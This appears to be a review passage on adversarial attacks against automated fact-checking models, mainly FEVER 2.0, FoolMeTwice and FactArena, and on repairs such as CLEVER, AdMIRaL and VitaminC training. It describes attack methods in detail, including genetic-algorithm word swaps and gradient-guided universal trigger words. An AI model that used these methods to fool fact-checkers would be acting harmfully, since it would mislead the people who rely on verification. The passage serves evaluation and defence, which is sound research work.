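Hidey and colleagues at Columbia also used a program for one of their attacks. It replaced individual words in FEVER claims using a genetic algorithm, which makes many variants, keeps the most damaging and alters them again. The replacements had similar or related meanings, such as "established" for "created" or "chief" for "leader". The program searched for changes that fooled a model trained to judge claims against gold evidence. People then removed ungrammatical and mislabelled results.

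The systems' average FEVER score on 71 valid claims of this kind was 28.87%, close to their score on the date rewrites. Their label accuracy was almost the same, at 29.08%, so most failures were wrong labels rather than missing evidence. Checking by hand didn't remove every bad claim. The team submitted about 224 of these claims, and if half of them were in the hidden set, the organisers rejected more than a third of that half.

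Another method looks for a single word that causes errors when placed in front of many different claims. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, used this method, known as a universal trigger, against a RoBERTa model trained on FEVER. Starting from a placeholder word a, the program looks for the word w that minimises

(e_w − e_a) · ∇L.

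Here e_w and e_a are the lists of numbers that represent the two words inside the model. L is the model's loss for the wrong label the attacker wants, which falls as the model gets closer to giving that label, and ∇L is the gradient of L. The formula estimates how much each replacement would change the loss, so the program doesn't have to test every word in the vocabulary. Unlike hand-written rules, the program needs access to the inside of the model.

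The automated method found words that sharply lowered the model's score, but many of them changed the truth of the claim. On SUPPORTED claims, the model's F1 score fell from 93.8 out of 100 to 1.4 when the method added "only" and to 1.7 when it added "nothing". "Nothing" can reverse a claim, so the model may be right to answer REFUTED.

Atanasova and colleagues therefore added a second model that scored how close the altered claim was to the original, and searched for words that both fooled the fact-checker and preserved the claim's meaning. The ten best triggers for turning SUPPORTED into REFUTED had lowered the average F1 to 6.0 without the similarity check, but lowered it only to 70.2 with it. The original attack had probably worked largely by changing what the claims meant. The new search still selected "never", which can clearly reverse a claim's meaning and lowered F1 to 4.8.

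The triggers still produced awkward sentences, so the team trained GPT-2 to write a new claim from a piece of evidence and a list of trigger words. Another model removed claims that seemed to have the wrong label. RoBERTa's macro-F1 was 86.6 on ordinary claims, 53.4 on claims written with the original triggers and 63.5 on claims written with the meaning-preserving triggers. The paper reports relative drops of 38.4% and 23.8%, but the second is 26.7% when calculated from its scores.

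The paper calls the method fully automatic, yet people had to label the claims for the evaluation. Two annotators judged each claim, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement on labels was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The generated claims often didn't match their intended labels, with a macro-F1 of 56.6 for the first group and 60.7 for the second. One claim generated as REFUTED was "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region." The evidence places Uganda in that region, which doesn't establish whether Uganda is "against" it.

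Atanasova and colleagues tested RoBERTa on the released FEVER 2.0 claims as well as their own generated claims. Its macro-F1 was 60.0 on one set and 64.4 on the other. The paper's wording is unclear about which score belongs to which set, but they report that the FEVER 2.0 claims lowered performance more. The difference is small, so by 2020 a generator could lower an inference model's performance nearly as much as a collection of largely human-designed attacks.

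### A game that rewards fair but difficult claims

People can also write a large collection of claims by hand if enough of them take part. For *Fool Me Twice*, Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) collected 12,968 claims through a game played by Google employees. Each player received a Wikipedia page, wrote a true or false claim about it and marked the evidence. Other players then had to pick the false claim out of two.

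The scoring discouraged both easy and unfair claims. A voter earned the most points by answering correctly right away. Waiting or asking for evidence reduced the voter's points, and the author received the difference. If the voter chose wrongly, neither received those points. An author therefore did best with a claim that was hard to judge at first but clear once the voter had read the evidence. In FEVER 2.0, by contrast, an attack's raw potency rose whenever a system failed, whatever the reason.

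Voters were wrong 20.4% of the time. The researchers inspected the 25 claims that voters had found hardest and removed three that were incorrect. In a separate sample of 50 claims that had fooled both people and models, two had wrong labels and two lacked necessary evidence. That error rate is low for such a difficult sample, though some other labels are debatable. For example, the claim that animal hunts in the Colosseum continued until the 10th century is labeled REFUTED, but the evidence, which is that they continued "until at least 523", doesn't rule out later hunts. NOT ENOUGH INFO might fit better, but the game had no such label.

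A BERT model with gold evidence labelled 78.1% of FoolMeTwice claims correctly, compared with 93.3% of SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims in FEVER. Without evidence, it labelled 61.9% of FoolMeTwice claims correctly, compared with 79.1% in FEVER, which suggests that FoolMeTwice claims contain fewer clues to their labels. On the FEVER claims it couldn't guess without evidence, its accuracy with evidence was 79.3%, almost the same as on all of FoolMeTwice. Much of FoolMeTwice's extra difficulty may therefore come from having fewer clues rather than from requiring harder reasoning.

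The authors' tools also influenced what they wrote. As they wrote, they saw which sentences a keyword search would find and which words it had matched, so they could avoid those words. A keyword search returned 28.3% of the evidence for their claims in its first ten results, compared with 53.2% for FEVER. A search that compared meanings returned 51.0% for their claims and 58.7% for FEVER, a much smaller gap.

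### Language models as attackers

Newer language models can do work that previously required a person. In an experiment described by Liu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write pairs of claims and evidence like those in the hand-built symmetric test. A Chinese-language model's accuracy fell from 86.69% on the original dataset, CHEF, to 57.84% on the new pairs. This drop of about 29 points is close to BERT's 28-point drop on the hand-built test, although the languages and datasets differ.

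In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write progressively harder claims. They used their system, FactArena, to test 16 language models from 2025 or earlier. They started with 400 complex claims, half from HoVer and half from FEVEROUS, a dataset whose evidence includes tables. The models made no mistakes on 85 of them.

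FactArena then had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite those 85 claims to reverse their labels, without simply inserting "not". Average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. If every model still answered a claim correctly, o4-mini used other models' criticisms of their reasoning to write a harder version that was supposed to keep the same meaning. Accuracy kept falling in later rounds, but more slowly.

Some of the first drop would probably have happened with any new claims, because the researchers had selected the 85 for producing no errors, and some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses between two labels.

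Wrong labels may explain more of it. Each new claim was labeled according to the instructions given to o4-mini, and Lin and colleagues report no human check that o4-mini followed them. People did check the models that judged the contestants, and agreed with their joint verdict in 75% of a sample of comparisons, but this check did not measure whether the claims were labeled correctly.

The paper's main example shows how this can go wrong. The original claim, which is true, is that the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted the world's best goalkeeper in 1992 and 1993. The reversed version, which is false, is that he never received this recognition. The harder version restores both wins but adds that "debates persist" about whether they were the peak of his career. It is still labelled REFUTED, although the false part is gone. That label is defensible only because FactArena treats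 a whole claim as false if any detail is unsupported. Under FEVER's rules, the claim would be SUPPORTED or NOT ENOUGH INFO, depending on the evidence about the debates.

Other rewrites also changed the original meaning. One false claim placed Antietam, a battle of the American Civil War, after an American landing in the Second World War. The second rewrite calls this a common misconception, so it no longer makes the false claim. Another rewrite ends by telling the reader to verify the connection between two people. These are only examples, but they are consistent with the finding by Cen and colleagues that annotators rejected more than half of a sample of rewrites by current models.

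### Cost and scale

Automation didn't always produce more claims or save time. The table compares the amount of material with the human work and the time or money reported.

| Method | Claims produced | Human work | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules, 2019 | 21,348 | Writing 61 rules, checking a sample | – |
| SEARs, all FEVER claims | 3,668 | Checking a sample | More than two months |
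| WordNet paraphraser | 14,046 | Checking a sample | – |
| Samsung generator | 104 submitted | Labelling every claim, finding evidence | – |
| Trigger words with GPT-2 | 312 | Labelling every claim | 29 or 169 minutes to find triggers, 31 hours to train each generator |
| FoolMeTwice | 12,968 | Writing every claim, marking evidence, voting | – |
| FactArena | 85 claims, each rewritten at least once | None reported for labels | About $15 and three hours per model tested |

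The hand-written rules produced nearly six times as many claims as the full set of SEARs rules, because once people had understood a pattern, a program could apply it thousands of times. The Samsung generator could write any number of sentences, but every usable claim needed a label and most needed evidence. This extra work may be why the team submitted only 155 of the 1,000 claims the contest allowed.

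FactArena is cheap largely because it omits that work. Its cost also covers testing a model at several stages of fact-checking, so it isn't directly comparable with the time it takes to write an attack.

### Variety and explanation

People tend to test the weaknesses they already suspect. The 61 rules cover only common sentence patterns, and the contest attacks focus on problems such as dates, sizes and linked pages. SEARs found errors that few people would think to look for. In one question-answering model, replacing "?" with "??" turned 202 correct answers into wrong ones, about 3% of the total. Changing "color" to "colour" altered 2.2% of the correct answers from a model that answers questions about images.

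Many human writers can also produce more variety than a small team. Eisenschlos and colleagues sorted their sample of 50 especially difficult claims by strategy. Reasoning about time accounted for 26%, other reasoning for 26%, paraphrase for 22%, misleading the search for 16%, and points on which Wikipedia contains opposing views for 8%. The 2019 teams had tried versions of most of these strategies, which suggests that the kinds of difficulty they chose also occur to other people. One player in the game referred to the baseball pitcher Hal Newhouser by his nickname, "Prince Hal", which led the search to passages about the nickname and away from his later career at a bank.

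The cause of a failure is easier to identify when the attack makes an explicit change, and this matters more than whether a person or a program designed the attack. A SEARs rule that changes "color" to "colour" is as easy to interpret as a hand-written one, because the original and the rewrite differ in one known way. Claims from the Samsung generator have no original to compare them with, so if a system fails on the Remmina claim, the cause could be the search, the combination of two facts or the odd wording.

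FactArena keeps the original claim, but its later rewrites change too much at once. They add background, opinions and long subordinate clauses, and sometimes change the facts. A wrong answer may then come from weak reasoning, but it could equally come from the extra material or from a label that no longer fits the rewritten claim.

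## Can the weaknesses be repaired once they are known?

Some weaknesses can be repaired, at least on the kinds of claims that exposed them. The Columbia team made the only repair in FEVER 2.0. Its new system did much better on rewritten dates and conjunctions but slightly worse on multi-hop claims, and it still scored zero on claims that related one event to another. Later researchers have mostly repaired either retrieval or inference alone, so it is less clear how much their methods would improve a complete system.

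### The Columbia repair

Hidey and colleagues made three main changes. First, their new system chose Wikipedia pages in sequence. It collected candidate pages from a keyword search, Google and the names in the claim, then used a pointer network to pick five. A pointer network is a neural network that selects items from a list one at a time, with each choice depending partly on the earlier ones. The system assessed each page by its title, because a whole article was too long for BERT.

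The second change was to predict the evidence and the label together. Another pointer network picked five sentences and gave a label after each one. For the claim "Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya", the first sentence might give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii. The correct label is then NOT ENOUGH INFO, because nothing yet shows that he is Michelle Obama's husband. Once a second sentence supplies the marriage, the label becomes REFUTED. Training on these sequences gave the model examples of incomplete evidence, and five labels to learn from instead of one. For its verdict, the system averaged the label probabilities across steps.

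The third change was a set of hand-written date rules, which the team added because it considered neural networks unreliable with numbers. A program looked for a date in the claim and another in the best evidence sentence. It then checked whether the evidence date fell within a range, added or subtracted years, or compared the two dates directly. The paper's example is a claim that Latvia was still a Soviet republic "3 years after 2009":

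1. The program adds 3 to 2009 and gets 2012.
2. It takes 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved, from the evidence.
3. It compares 2012 with 1991 and labels the claim REFUTED.

The answer is right, but the program has no information about what happened in 1991. If the rule requires the two years to match, it would also reject the true claim that Latvia was a Soviet republic 3 years after 1980.

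### Results by attack

The table compares the team's original and repaired systems on the released half of its own claims. Claim counts are calculated from the published percentages. Among claims that need evidence, recall is the share for which the system found all of it.

| Attack | Claims | Recall (%) | Label accuracy (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date rewriting | 142 | 79.59 → 79.59 | 30.99 → 53.52 | 27.46 → 42.25 |
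| Conjunction | 59 | 92.00 → 92.00 | 16.95 → 40.68 | 16.95 → 40.68 |
| Unverifiable detail | 25 | – | 48.00 → 80.00 | 48.00 → 80.00 |
| Ambiguous names | 24 | 62.50 → 79.17 | 70.83 → 79.17 | 58.33 → 70.83 |
| Word replacement | 84 | 65.71 → 75.71 | 33.33 → 29.76 | 25.00 → 26.19 |
| Multi-hop | 86 | 29.07 → 45.35 | 55.81 → 33.72 | 19.77 → 17.44 |
| Multi-hop temporal | 30 | 10.34 → 13.79 | 3.33 → 3.33 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

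Only the first three gains in FEVER score were statistically significant. Two of them were on attacks that required evidence, and recall didn't change on either, so those two gains came entirely from better labels.

On multi-hop claims, the repaired system was better at finding evidence but worse at inferring the right label from it. It found complete evidence for 39 of the 86 claims, up from 25, but mislabelled 24 of those 39. The original had mislabelled eight of its 25. Hidey and colleagues suspect that the new model had learned which labels were likely instead of how to judge a claim from the evidence.

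The system may have started answering NOT ENOUGH INFO more often, which could explain part of this pattern. Accuracy rose on the claims with an unverifiable detail, all of which have that label, and on the conjunctions, more than half of which do, but fell on these multi-hop claims, none of which do. More frequent use of the label can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose on the claims with ambiguous names, which are all SUPPORTED. The paper doesn't break the results down by label.

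The team also removed its changes one by one and tested the system on the 1,174 released claims from all the breakers. The full system scored 43.36%, compared with 36.20% for the original. Removing the date rules lowered the score to 41.91%, and also removing the page ranking lowered it to 39.86%. The remaining gain, about half of the total, presumably came from predicting evidence and labels together, although the original was also trained differently.

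The gain was smaller on the hidden claims. Thorne and colleagues report that the repaired system's resilience rose by 3.69 points to 36.61%, and its ordinary FEVER score by 1.72 points to 68.80%. It ranked second in resilience, behind Papelo, but was only about three and a half points above a program that always answers NOT ENOUGH INFO.

The repair produced a gain of 3.69 points, which gives little reason to think the attacks were easy to fix. Kim and Allan mistook the result for a much larger gain and suggested that the repair had succeeded because the attacks lacked variety.

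The Columbia team was also largely repairing damage from its own attacks, an advantage most defenders would lack. Its date rules handle phrases such as "before", "between" and "4 years before", which its own attack program had inserted. The contest therefore didn't test how well a team could repair weaknesses that someone else had found. Hidey and colleagues acknowledge that a system like theirs may need a separate fix for each attack as attackers change their methods. They suggest rewriting unfamiliar claims to look more like FEVER claims, which might protect against several attacks at once.

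### Searching until the evidence is complete

The Columbia system still missed some of the evidence for more than half of the multi-hop claims. *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification* (Aly and Vlachos, 2022) addresses this problem with a search method called AdMIRaL. One of the paper's examples is the false claim that an Iraqi comedian born in 1973 hosted the 66th Primetime Emmy Awards. Searching for Iraqi comedians doesn't help. The system has to find the page on the ceremony, which names Seth Meyers as the host, and then look up Meyers.

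AdMIRaL first runs an ordinary search and keeps the five most relevant sentences. A language model then generates the title of a further page, using the claim and those sentences. It scores each combination of sentences S and new page d by

score(S, d) = P(S | c, E) × P(d | c, E, S),

where c is the claim and E is the set of sentences found so far. The first factor is the probability that the model assigns to those sentences, and the second is the probability of the new page given them. A page about Meyers can therefore score highly because a sentence names him, even though the claim doesn't.

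Before each new search, another model checks whether the evidence is complete. It matches each part of the claim to a phrase in the evidence and marks the pair as equivalent, contradictory or unrelated. If any part has no related phrase, the search continues. After the first search in the Emmy example, nothing in the evidence relates to "by an Iraqi comedian", so AdMIRaL searches again.

Aly and Vlachos tested AdMIRaL on the Columbia team's attack claims. For those that needed two pages, it raised recall among the first five results from 54% with the initial search to 74%. The share of claims with exactly the right pages rose less, from 48% to 56%. On ordinary FEVER claims that needed two pages, that share nearly doubled, from 26% to 51%.

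These figures measure whether the system found the right pages, not whether it reached the right verdict, and the Columbia repair shows that labels can get worse while retrieval improves. The check for missing evidence was right only 70% of the time when it judged the evidence for multi-hop FEVER claims incomplete. Aly and Vlachos add that its logic isn't suited to time ranges or numbers, so it offers little help with the reasoning in the date attacks or SubsetNum.

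### Subtracting the shortcut

Other repairs target the inference step, where models had learned to guess labels from phrases such as "did not". In *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed CLEVER, a method that trains one model on claims with evidence and a second on claims alone, then subtracts the second model's output from the first's. The second model can only learn shortcuts or general knowledge, so the subtraction should leave what the evidence contributed.

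In one of their examples, the claim and the evidence list the states where the electric chair was an optional method of execution, but one list has Idaho where the other has Virginia. The correct label is REFUTED. The calculation is:

| | SUPPORTED | REFUTED |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and evidence | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Claim alone | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Difference | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Difference converted to probabilities | 0.46 | 0.54 |

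The first model was still wrong, but the evidence had made it slightly less confident than the second, and the subtraction turned that small difference into the right answer. The same arithmetic can cause errors. If the claim had been true and the two models had produced the same numbers, CLEVER would have rejected it. Xu and colleagues recognise the related problem that subtraction can remove useful information when a claim contains no obvious cue.

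CLEVER raised BERT's accuracy from 72.08% to 84.73% on the symmetric test, in which the label can't be predicted from the claim alone. On 766 adversarial claims, accuracy rose from 61.93% to 68.34%. That is a gain of 6.4 points, or about 10% of the original score, though Liu and colleagues' survey reports it as about 10 points. CrossAug, an earlier method that generates extra training examples, gained almost seven points on the symmetric test and nothing on the adversarial claims, so removing shortcuts doesn't always protect a model against attacks. Xu and colleagues also found that errors remained on claims requiring arithmetic or several steps of reasoning.

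A later method, *Causal Walk* (2024), applies a different form of causal adjustment to multi-hop claims. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work on multi-hop claims written as attacks.

### Training on contrasting evidence

Another approach is to train a model on examples in which the shortcuts don't work. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay built the VitaminC dataset from edits to Wikipedia, as described in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021). Annotators examined about 305,000 edited sentences and found that 35% of the edits changed a fact. For each of these, they tried to write two claims, one true only before the edit and one true only after. One edit raised the reported sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the claim that fewer than 5 million had been sold was true according to the old sentence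 and false according to the new one.

A model can't label both versions correctly from the claim alone, or by checking whether the claim and evidence share most of their words. The dataset contains nearly 489,000 pairs of claims and evidence, including some made with invented edits to evidence from FEVER.

The table shows the label accuracy of one model, a large version of ALBERT, after training on different data. The FEVER 2.0 column covers only SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims. MNLI is a general dataset for language inference.

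| Training data | Ordinary FEVER (%) | FEVER 2.0 (%) | Symmetric test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.47 | 72.58 | 87.08 |
| FEVER and MNLI | 96.81 | 69.97 | 89.75 |
| VitaminC | 75.99 | 82.51 | 94.80 |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 96.05 | 80.94 | 94.80 |

Training on both datasets raised accuracy on the attack claims by more than eight points and lowered it on ordinary claims by less than half a point. The amount of data doesn't explain the improvement, because accuracy on the attack claims kept rising as the share of VitaminC examples increased in a training set fixed at 100,000 examples.

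The gain on the symmetric test is less surprising, because the team made its invented edits by the same procedure as that test. The FEVER 2.0 claims are a fairer test because other people wrote them. Annotators had also avoided copying exact figures and often wrote "more than" or "less than" instead, which may have prepared the model for rewritten dates and comparisons. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report results for each attack. The model also received the gold evidence, so it didn't have to find the evidence itself, which is where most systems had failed on multi-hop claims.

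### How many attacks have a defence?

In 2025, Liu and colleagues counted 53 attacks on fact-checking systems and found that researchers had proposed defences against 13 of them. Those 13 were ten of the 38 attacks on claims, two of the 13 on evidence, and one of the two on both.

The count of 13 would be lower if it included only defences that work. Of the ten attacks on claims, seven came from the Columbia team, and the survey counts them all because the team tested its repaired system on them. Only three of the seven showed a significant improvement in FEVER score. The survey lists the multi-hop temporal attack as having a defence, although the system scored zero on it before and after the repair, and later describes the same attack as unsolved. The other three attacks on claims are the rewriting attacks that Thorne and colleagues compared in 2019. CLEVER was not designed specifically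 to counter them. The survey lists no defence for SubsetNum.

Newer models have made some repairs unnecessary. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, rejected more than 93% of claims containing a false range without any special rules. But progress since 2019 hasn't fully removed the weaknesses. In the 2026 experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues described earlier, a small current model was about 24 points less accurate on FEVER 2.0 claims than on ordinary ones, counting only claims that had evidence to find.

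### Should systems train on attacks?

The Columbia team trained its repaired system only on ordinary FEVER claims. Training on the attack claims themselves would be a more direct repair, but a system might then learn to handle those claims and little else.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this with a randomised experiment. Some workers wrote ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages, while others tried to write questions that would fool a model and earned a bonus for each success. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

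Training on questions that had fooled BERT helped models answer other adversarial questions. On three existing adversarial test sets, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 6.2 to 9.3 percentage points more often than after training on ordinary questions. But across 12 other datasets, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse. Adding the new questions to an existing training set, instead of using them alone, gave similar results.

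Much of the harm may come from selecting only the questions that fooled the model. On a set of ordinary questions, RoBERTa answered 51.0% exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 41.4% after training on questions that had fooled BERT. When Kaushik and colleagues instead drew the training questions at random from all those written to fool BERT, including the failures, the figure was 50.6%. FEVER 2.0 encouraged the same kind of selection, since breakers could test samples and drop the claims that systems answered correctly.

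There is also evidence for adversarial training. Kaushik and colleagues cite work in which models improved over several rounds of attack and retraining, and did better on the original test when their training data mixed ordinary and adversarial examples. In fact-checking, however, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay found little benefit from adding ANLI, a set of inference examples that people had written to fool models. Accuracy on FEVER 2.0 claims was 73%, almost the same as with FEVER alone. In Aarnes and Setty's experiment with edited numbers, the training made their model much less accurate on pairs from VitaminC. VitaminC's success suggests that well-matched pairs of examples are more useful than examples chosen because a model failed on them.

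Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to using such examples as a standard test. If a benchmark contains only examples that one model got wrong, a new model can outscore the first just by making different mistakes. The benchmark may also leave out skills that the first model had mastered, so a loss of those skills would go unnoticed. They also worry that examples written by experts tend to reflect the problems experts already find interesting.

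On the other side, DynaBench's developers, whose platform lets people write examples to fool models, argue that ordinary benchmarks soon become too easy and contain accidental cues. Bowman and Dahl accept that these problems are real but would solve them with larger, harder and more carefully labelled benchmarks. FEVER's ordinary claims are also contrived, since annotators wrote them from single Wikipedia sentences, so avoiding attacks wouldn't make the test natural.

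Their criticism applies only partly to FEVER 2.0. They accept expert-written sets that diagnose a particular failure, and occasional adversarial competitions alongside an ordinary benchmark. FEVER 2.0 reported an ordinary FEVER score alongside resilience, and its attacks targeted eight systems instead of one. But it was smaller than their standard requires. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand examples, and the contest's hidden half had only 1,180.

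### Do the repairs carry over to real claims?

Hidey and colleagues at Columbia chose their attacks partly because real claims pose similar difficulties. They cite research showing that professional fact-checkers must combine several sources and that automated systems struggle with claims such as "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa." A system that became better at combining evidence or comparing dates should therefore be more useful outside the contest. But the team also lists difficulties that its attacks don't cover, including claims about causes and personal testimony.

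A retrieval repair may be hard to transfer to other sources. Aly and Vlachos tested AdMIRaL only on Wikipedia, while professional fact-checkers also use news reports and scientific papers. The creators of the test datasets also used Wikipedia's links between pages to build multi-hop claims, and such claims may suit a method that moves from one page to another.

Shortcuts also differ between real and invented claims. According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), the cues in FEVER come from its annotators' habits and are a more serious problem than those in Liar and MultiFC, two collections of real claims, which reflect political viewpoints. Xu and colleagues suspect that the cues in real claims are more serious, because a name such as Donald Trump's can become associated with false claims.

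Xu and colleagues tested CLEVER on real claims from MultiFC, and it did better than BERT and the other methods they tried. However, all 532 claims in the test were ones that a model had misjudged without seeing evidence. Each claim had just two possible labels, so a program that always reversed that model's answer would have scored 100%. CLEVER pushes verdicts away from a claim-only model's answer, so it had a large advantage on this test. The result doesn't show whether CLEVER would improve accuracy on all the claims a fact-checker receives.

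Usmanova and colleagues' results on the real claims in AVeriTeC suggest that repairing inference alone would leave a large problem with evidence retrieval. Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse with evidence from a keyword search than with gold evidence, and CLEVER and VitaminC would not help a system find better evidence. The model also did nearly as well with no evidence as with gold evidence, so a repaired system could score well on AVeriTeC by using published fact-checks it had memorized. Claims that no one has yet checked would be a better test.
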